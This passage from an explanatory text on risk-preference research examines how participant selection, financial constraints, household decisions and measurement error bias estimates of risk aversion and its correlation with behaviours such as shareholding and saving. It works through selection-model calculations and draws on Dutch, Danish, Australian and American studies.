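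People also need the money and opportunity to act on their preferences. Someone with no savings can't buy shares, and someone without a marketable skill may be unable to work for themselves. Charness and colleagues controlled for income but not for wealth, which matters more for most of the behaviours they studied. Finally, couples often decide together, so one partner's attitude to risk may be a poor predictor of whether the household owns shares.

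A rough calculation shows how much these last two factors could matter. Suppose that, among people with savings, half own shares and the true correlation between risk preference and shareholding is 0.30.

- If another half of the population has no savings and therefore no shares, the correlation in the whole population falls to 0.17.
- If couples act on the average of their two preferences, which correlate at 0.3 with each other, one partner's preference predicts the decision at only 0.14.
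- If researchers measure that preference with a lottery task that has a reliability of 0.25, they will observe a correlation of 0.07.

This is about as strong as the links between Holt and Laury's task and health habits among American adults. The assumptions are only illustrative, and a preference that hardly affected anyone's decisions could produce a correlation just as low. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by studying single people with savings. If constraints and joint decisions are hiding a real effect, risk preference should predict shareholding much better in that group.

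## How does the choice of participants bias laboratory estimates?

Few single people with savings take part in laboratory experiments. Most participants are students who answered an e-mail or a poster. People can be missing from the data for three reasons: researchers may invite only students, some people they invite don't take part, and some participants quit partway or skip questions.

Losing these people can shift the sample's average risk aversion, change how noisy the answers are, or distort the correlation between risk aversion and behaviour. These effects can occur separately, so a sample can give a badly wrong average and still give almost the right correlation.

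### A model of taking part

Economists usually analyse this problem with a model that Heckman developed in the 1970s. Each person has some willingness to take part, W, and takes part if W is above a cut-off c. Suppose that W and risk aversion both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is a. If a share p of people take part, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, then among participants:

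mean risk aversion = a × λ, where λ = φ(c) / p

variance of risk aversion = 1 − a²k, where k = λ(λ − c)

For example, suppose that 20% of people take part and that a is −0.3, so risk-takers are keener than cautious people.

1. The cut-off with 20% of people above it is 0.84, where the height of the bell curve is 0.28.
2. λ is 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40, which means that participants are on average 1.40 standard deviations more willing to take part than people in general.
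3. Their mean risk aversion is −0.3 × 1.40 = −0.42, or 0.42 standard deviations too low.
4. k is 1.40 × (1.40 − 0.84) = 0.78, so the variance is 1 − 0.09 × 0.78 = 0.93, only 7% smaller than in the population.

The average participant is then bolder than about two thirds of the population, which is a serious error for an economist who wants a typical value of ρ. It matters much less for prediction. Suppose that savings have a true correlation of 0.20 with risk aversion, and that taking part depends on savings only through risk aversion. The slope that links the two stays the same among participants, and the correlation falls only because risk aversion varies slightly less:

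0.20 × √0.93 / √(0.04 × 0.93 + 0.96) ≈ 0.19

Correlations suffer more when taking part also depends on the outcome for other reasons. People who save a lot may be more interested in a study about money, or they may not need the fee. If b is the correlation between W and savings, and t is the true correlation between savings and risk aversion, the correlation among participants is:

(t − abk) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − b²k))

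The next table applies this formula when 20% of people take part.

| Willingness and risk aversion (a) | Willingness and savings (b) | True correlation (t) | Correlation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.06 (through risk aversion only) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the last row, selection produces a correlation that does not exist in the population, and it is as large as the one between the SOEP's general question and smoking. Cautious people in this example tend to dislike the study, so those who take part often have another reason to do so, such as an interest in money, which goes with higher savings. Cautious participants therefore save more than cautious people in general.

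Studying only students also makes correlations harder to detect, because students hardly vary in many of the outcomes. Suppose people's inclination to own shares has a correlation of 0.30 with their willingness to take risks, and they buy shares once this inclination passes some threshold. The correlation between owning shares and willingness to take risks is then about 0.23 if 30% of a population own shares, but about 0.10 if only 2% do. Researchers would need roughly 150 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation and 730 to detect the second. With 2% ownership, a typical laboratory sample of 178 students would include three or four shareholders.

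### Students and the general population

The most detailed comparison of students with other people comes from the Netherlands. Von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (2011), in *Experts in Experiments*, gave the same lottery task to members of an internet panel that covers the Dutch population and to 178 students in a laboratory at Tilburg University. The panel's organisers draw its members from a population register and lend equipment to households without internet access.

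Everyone completed seven lists of lottery choices modelled on Holt and Laury's. In one list, the safer lottery paid 27 or 33 euros and the riskier one paid nothing or 69 euros. In other lists, participants could lose money on some of the riskier lotteries. A third of the panel members made hypothetical choices, while the others received a participation fee and had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their choices.

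Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated a model that separates risk aversion from loss aversion and from random choices. Its coefficient for risk aversion, γ, is similar to ρ but depends on the size of the payoffs in euros. The table includes a subgroup of panel members under 35 who had a university degree or were studying for one. The estimates in the last four rows come only from people who could earn money, and those in the first column exclude the under-35 subgroup. The value of the lottery is calculated from the median γ.

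| | Panel members | Young, university-educated panel members | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,787 | 96 | 178 |
| Lists with inconsistent answers | 34.7% | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| Median γ | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Value of a 50% chance of €69 | €17 | €24 | €25 |
| Median weight on losses relative to gains | 2.25 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| Median share of choices made at random | 7.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

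The students were less risk averse and made far fewer mistakes. The difference in median γ is about half a standard deviation, slightly more than the error in the worked example above.

The young, university-educated panel members answered at home but behaved much like the students in the laboratory, so the difference seems to come from who the participants were rather than where they answered. The researchers ran half of the laboratory sessions without an experimenter in the room and let those students leave as soon as they had finished. Students gave inconsistent answers in 18.4% of lists in these sessions and 16.2% in the ordinary ones, which is not a significant difference.

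Not every comparison finds that students are more willing to take risks than other adults. Von Gaudecker and colleagues cite a Danish study in which 90 students and 253 adults from the general population had similar average risk aversion. They suspect the study was too small to detect the difference, which is plausible, though Danish students may also differ from Dutch students.

The spread of preferences matters more for prediction than the average does. The middle 90% of the students had a γ between −0.02 and 0.05, compared with −0.036 and 0.10 in the panel, so the students' range was about half as wide. Suppose risk aversion has a correlation of 0.20 with some outcome in the whole population. If the standard deviation of risk aversion is half as large among students, and everything else that affects the outcome varies as much as it does in the population, the correlation among students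 is only about 0.10.

Students' more careful answers can't make up for the narrower spread of their preferences. If half the variation in a task's scores is random error, as Perez and colleagues found for paid tasks, a true correlation of 0.20 in the general population appears as 0.14. Among students, it would be 0.10 even if they made no errors. The student figure assumes that the model correctly separated preferences from mistakes. If some of the panel members' errors still count as preferences, the true difference in spread between the two groups is smaller.

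In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) made a similar comparison in the United States. They gave a paid survey to nearly all the undergraduates at one university, to a representative sample of Americans and to workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. The samples differed in their average behaviour, and the two non-student samples gave noisier answers, but the correlations between behaviours in the survey were similar in all three. Students who had taken part in laboratory experiments differed from other students in only a few respects.

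This is reassuring for researchers who use students to study how one preference relates to another. It is less relevant to whether lottery choices predict shareholding or insurance, because students have so little of either. Students also don't always give less noisy answers than other people. Falk and colleagues chose their survey questions using data from students in Bonn. Chapman and colleagues report that measurement error was generally higher in those data than in their own samples, which were mostly non-students.

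### Volunteers, gambles and show-up fees

Invitations to experiments often mention that part of the pay depends on chance. Suppose that an experiment offers a 10% chance of 300 euros, and that attending takes time and effort that people value at 20 euros. A risk-neutral person values the offer at 30 euros and comes. A person with a ρ of 0.37 values it at about 8 euros and stays at home. An experiment that pays only by lottery may therefore attract risk-takers.

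Most laboratories also pay a guaranteed show-up fee. With a fee of 15 euros, the same offer is worth 45 euros to the risk-neutral person and about 31 euros to the cautious one, so both come. The fee makes the sample more risk averse than it would otherwise be.

This argument explains why a fee would bring back cautious people, but not why they would be overrepresented. Whatever the fee, the offer is worth less to a cautious person than to a bold one. Participants would be more cautious than the population only if cautious and bold people also differed in some other way. For example, risk-takers may have more exciting things to do than take part in an experiment.

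Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2009), in *Risk Attitudes, Randomization To Treatment, And Self-Selection Into Experiments*, found that guaranteed fees can make samples more risk averse. They invited a random sample of adults by letter to a field experiment in Denmark. According to von Gaudecker and colleagues, 253 of the 664 people invited (38%) took part, and ignoring selection led to an overestimate of the population's average risk aversion.

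Researchers usually don't know how the people who stayed away from an experiment would have chosen. Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2010), in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?*, solved this by measuring preferences before they recruited anyone for the laboratory. They ran short experiments during compulsory economics classes at the University of Melbourne, where 98% of the students present agreed to take part. Of the 1,173 students in the data, 510 chose one of six lotteries, which ranged from a guaranteed 22 dollars (lottery 1) to a 50% chance of 60 dollars (lottery 6). The others played a trust game.

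In the same class, students could tick a box if they were interested in future experiments. About three months later, those who had ticked it received an e-mail asking them to register. Those who registered then received an invitation to the laboratory. About 74% of the students had ticked the box, but only 24% registered, 14% signed up for a session and 12% came.

The average lottery number chosen was 3.40 among the 58 laboratory participants who had done the lottery task, compared with 3.64 among all 510 students. The participants were slightly more cautious, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). Cleave and colleagues report finding no selection bias in risk preferences.

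Participants were about 0.14 standard deviations more cautious than the other students, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 standard deviations bolder to 0.40 more cautious. When 12% take part, λ is 1.67, so this range corresponds to a correlation between willingness to take part and risk aversion of about −0.07 to 0.24. The study is good evidence against the idea that laboratories mainly attract risk-takers, but it can't rule out a substantial bias towards caution.

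Results from the trust game are consistent with this. Each student decided how much of 20 dollars to send to an anonymous partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. Those who later came to the laboratory had sent 6.13 dollars on average, compared with 8.13 for the whole class (p = 0.02). Sending money is risky because the partner may return little or nothing, so cautious people may send less. But Cleave and colleagues point out that the amount sent also depends on generosity and on how much people expect to get back.

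They also found that women who came to the laboratory were less risk averse than women who didn't, while men who came were more risk averse than men who didn't, so the gap between the sexes was smaller among participants than in the whole class. Selection can therefore distort a comparison between groups even when it hardly changes the overall average. But this was the only clear result among nine such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level.

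In *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection, and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2020) found a much larger bias in Denmark. They invited 1,996 randomly chosen adults to sessions in hotels around the country, offering a random subset a fee of 500 kroner (about 100 dollars) and the rest 300 kroner. The higher fee attracted 24.1% of those offered it, compared with 18.1% for the lower fee. The 413 participants each made 40 choices between pairs of lotteries, with a 10% chance of being paid for one of those choices.

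Harrison and colleagues found that first-round estimates of average relative risk aversion were about twice as high when they did not correct for who took part and who returned for a second round. This bias arose even though participants closely resembled the wider population in age and sex, which researchers often take as a sign that a sample is representative. Participants' average age was 48.7, compared with 49.8 in a random sample of 50,000 Danes, and 48% were women, compared with 51%.

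The corrected average of ρ was about 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.86, so participants were on average roughly half a standard deviation more cautious than the population. In the selection model, a gap of that size requires a correlation of about +0.35 between willingness to take part and risk aversion. The correlation in the worked example was similar in size but had the opposite sign (−0.3).

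The correction can make a large practical difference. Using a version of the model that also allows for probability weighting, Harrison and colleagues estimated how much the average Dane would give up to avoid the risk in a lottery with equal chances of 4,500 and 50 kroner. The estimate was 34.6% of the lottery's average payoff without the correction and 1.7% with it.

The random fees make this study better than most. If people who come only for the higher fee differ in risk aversion from those who would come for the lower one, researchers can estimate how risk aversion changes with willingness to take part and extend the pattern to people who stayed away. But the two response rates are so similar that researchers can learn little from the fees. With a correlation of 0.35 between risk aversion and willingness to take part, the two groups of participants should differ in average risk aversion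 by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take almost 5,000 people per group, and the study had about 200.

Harrison and colleagues also used the distance from each person's home to the hotel, which helps somewhat, but the size of the correction probably still depends heavily on the assumption of bell curves, because the model has to extrapolate from the fifth of people who came to the rest. The tests for selection were highly significant, but they rely on the same assumption. The direction of the bias is more credible than the factor of two, because the earlier Danish study found a bias in the same direction and the Melbourne results tend in that direction too.

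Dropping the fee would not solve the problem. Harrison and colleagues note that researchers can't measure selection unless fees vary.

A bias of this size would still weaken most predictions only slightly. With a correlation of 0.35 and 21% of people taking part, a true correlation of 0.20 between risk aversion and an outcome falls to 0.19, provided that taking part isn't related to the outcome in other ways. Selection may have had a larger effect on the correlation between individual estimates of ρ in the first and second rounds, which was 0.54 without the correction and 0.36 with it. The uncorrected data may therefore make people's preferences look more stable than they are.

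### What remains in representative samples

In the German lottery experiment, Dohmen and colleagues avoided several of these problems by sending interviewers to randomly selected homes. Participants didn't have to travel or answer an advertisement, and because the lottery came at the end of a long interview, they probably didn't agree to the interview mainly because they liked gambling. The sample also included many older people and people who hadn't been to university, so attitudes and behaviour could vary as they do in the population.

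Interviewers still depended on people being at home and willing to talk. Reweighting the participants to match SOEP respondents can't fully correct for this, because those respondents also agreed to be interviewed.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues studied this kind of selection in the Dutch panel. Of 2,299 members who logged in, about 13% declined to take part after reading a short introduction. Another 80 dropped out, and the researchers excluded 138 for finishing faster than any of the students in the laboratory. That left 78% of those who had logged in.

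People who declined were older and less educated than those who finished. A third of those who declined were 65 or over, compared with 16% of those who finished. Offering payment raised participation by almost 10 percentage points, but it didn't seem to attract a different kind of person.

The researchers then gave more weight to participants who resembled the missing people. The table compares the averages with and without these weights, which also correct for differences between the panel and the Dutch population.

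| Average | Unweighted | Weighted | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (γ) | 0.0539 | 0.0520 | 0.25 |
| Weight on losses relative to gains | 10.5 | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| Share of choices made at random | 21.4% | 23.6% | 0.001 |

(The averages are much higher than the medians given earlier because a few people have extreme values.) Selection made the answers somewhat less noisy than they would be in the whole population, but it barely changed average risk aversion. It changed average γ by about 0.03 standard deviations, whereas students and the panel differ by about half a standard deviation.

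This seems to conflict with the Danish results, but weights can correct only for characteristics that researchers have recorded. They work if people of the same age, sex, education and so on are equally likely to take part whatever their attitude to risk. *Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behaviour in a Broad Population* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2009), an earlier analysis of 1,422 members of the same panel, found that such characteristics explained only a small part of the differences in preferences. Weights based on them could therefore miss most of the selection on risk aversion.

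The higher response rate is a better reason to trust the Dutch average. When 78% of people take part, λ is only 0.38. A correlation of 0.35 between willingness to take part and risk aversion would bias the average by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about half a standard deviation in Denmark. However, the 78% includes only people who had already joined a panel and logged in that weekend. People who refuse to join any panel could be different, and nobody has measured their choices.

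Taking part was also related to financial behaviour, which could distort correlations. About 31% of those who finished owned shares or similar investments, compared with 24% of those who declined. This difference implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between owning shares and willingness to complete the experiment. Even if that willingness also had a correlation of 0.3 with risk aversion, the correlation between risk aversion and owning shares would change by only about 0.01.

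Skipped questions can do more harm, because far more people are missing and their reasons often concern the outcome itself. In the smaller Dutch study of five risk measures, Charness and colleagues knew the savings of only 499 of their 1,122 participants, or 44%. Suppose the true correlation between risk aversion and savings is 0.20. If people with large savings are less willing to report them, but cautious people are as willing as anyone else at any given level of savings, the observed correlation stays close to 0.20. But cautious people may also be less willing to report their savings. If willingness to report has a correlation of −0.3 with both savings and risk aversion, the observed correlation falls to 0.15, which takes almost 80% more people to detect than a correlation of 0.20.

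Researchers can avoid the problem of participants skipping questions about their finances by taking the outcomes from official records, as Bokern and colleagues did. However, participants still have to agree to take part in the study.
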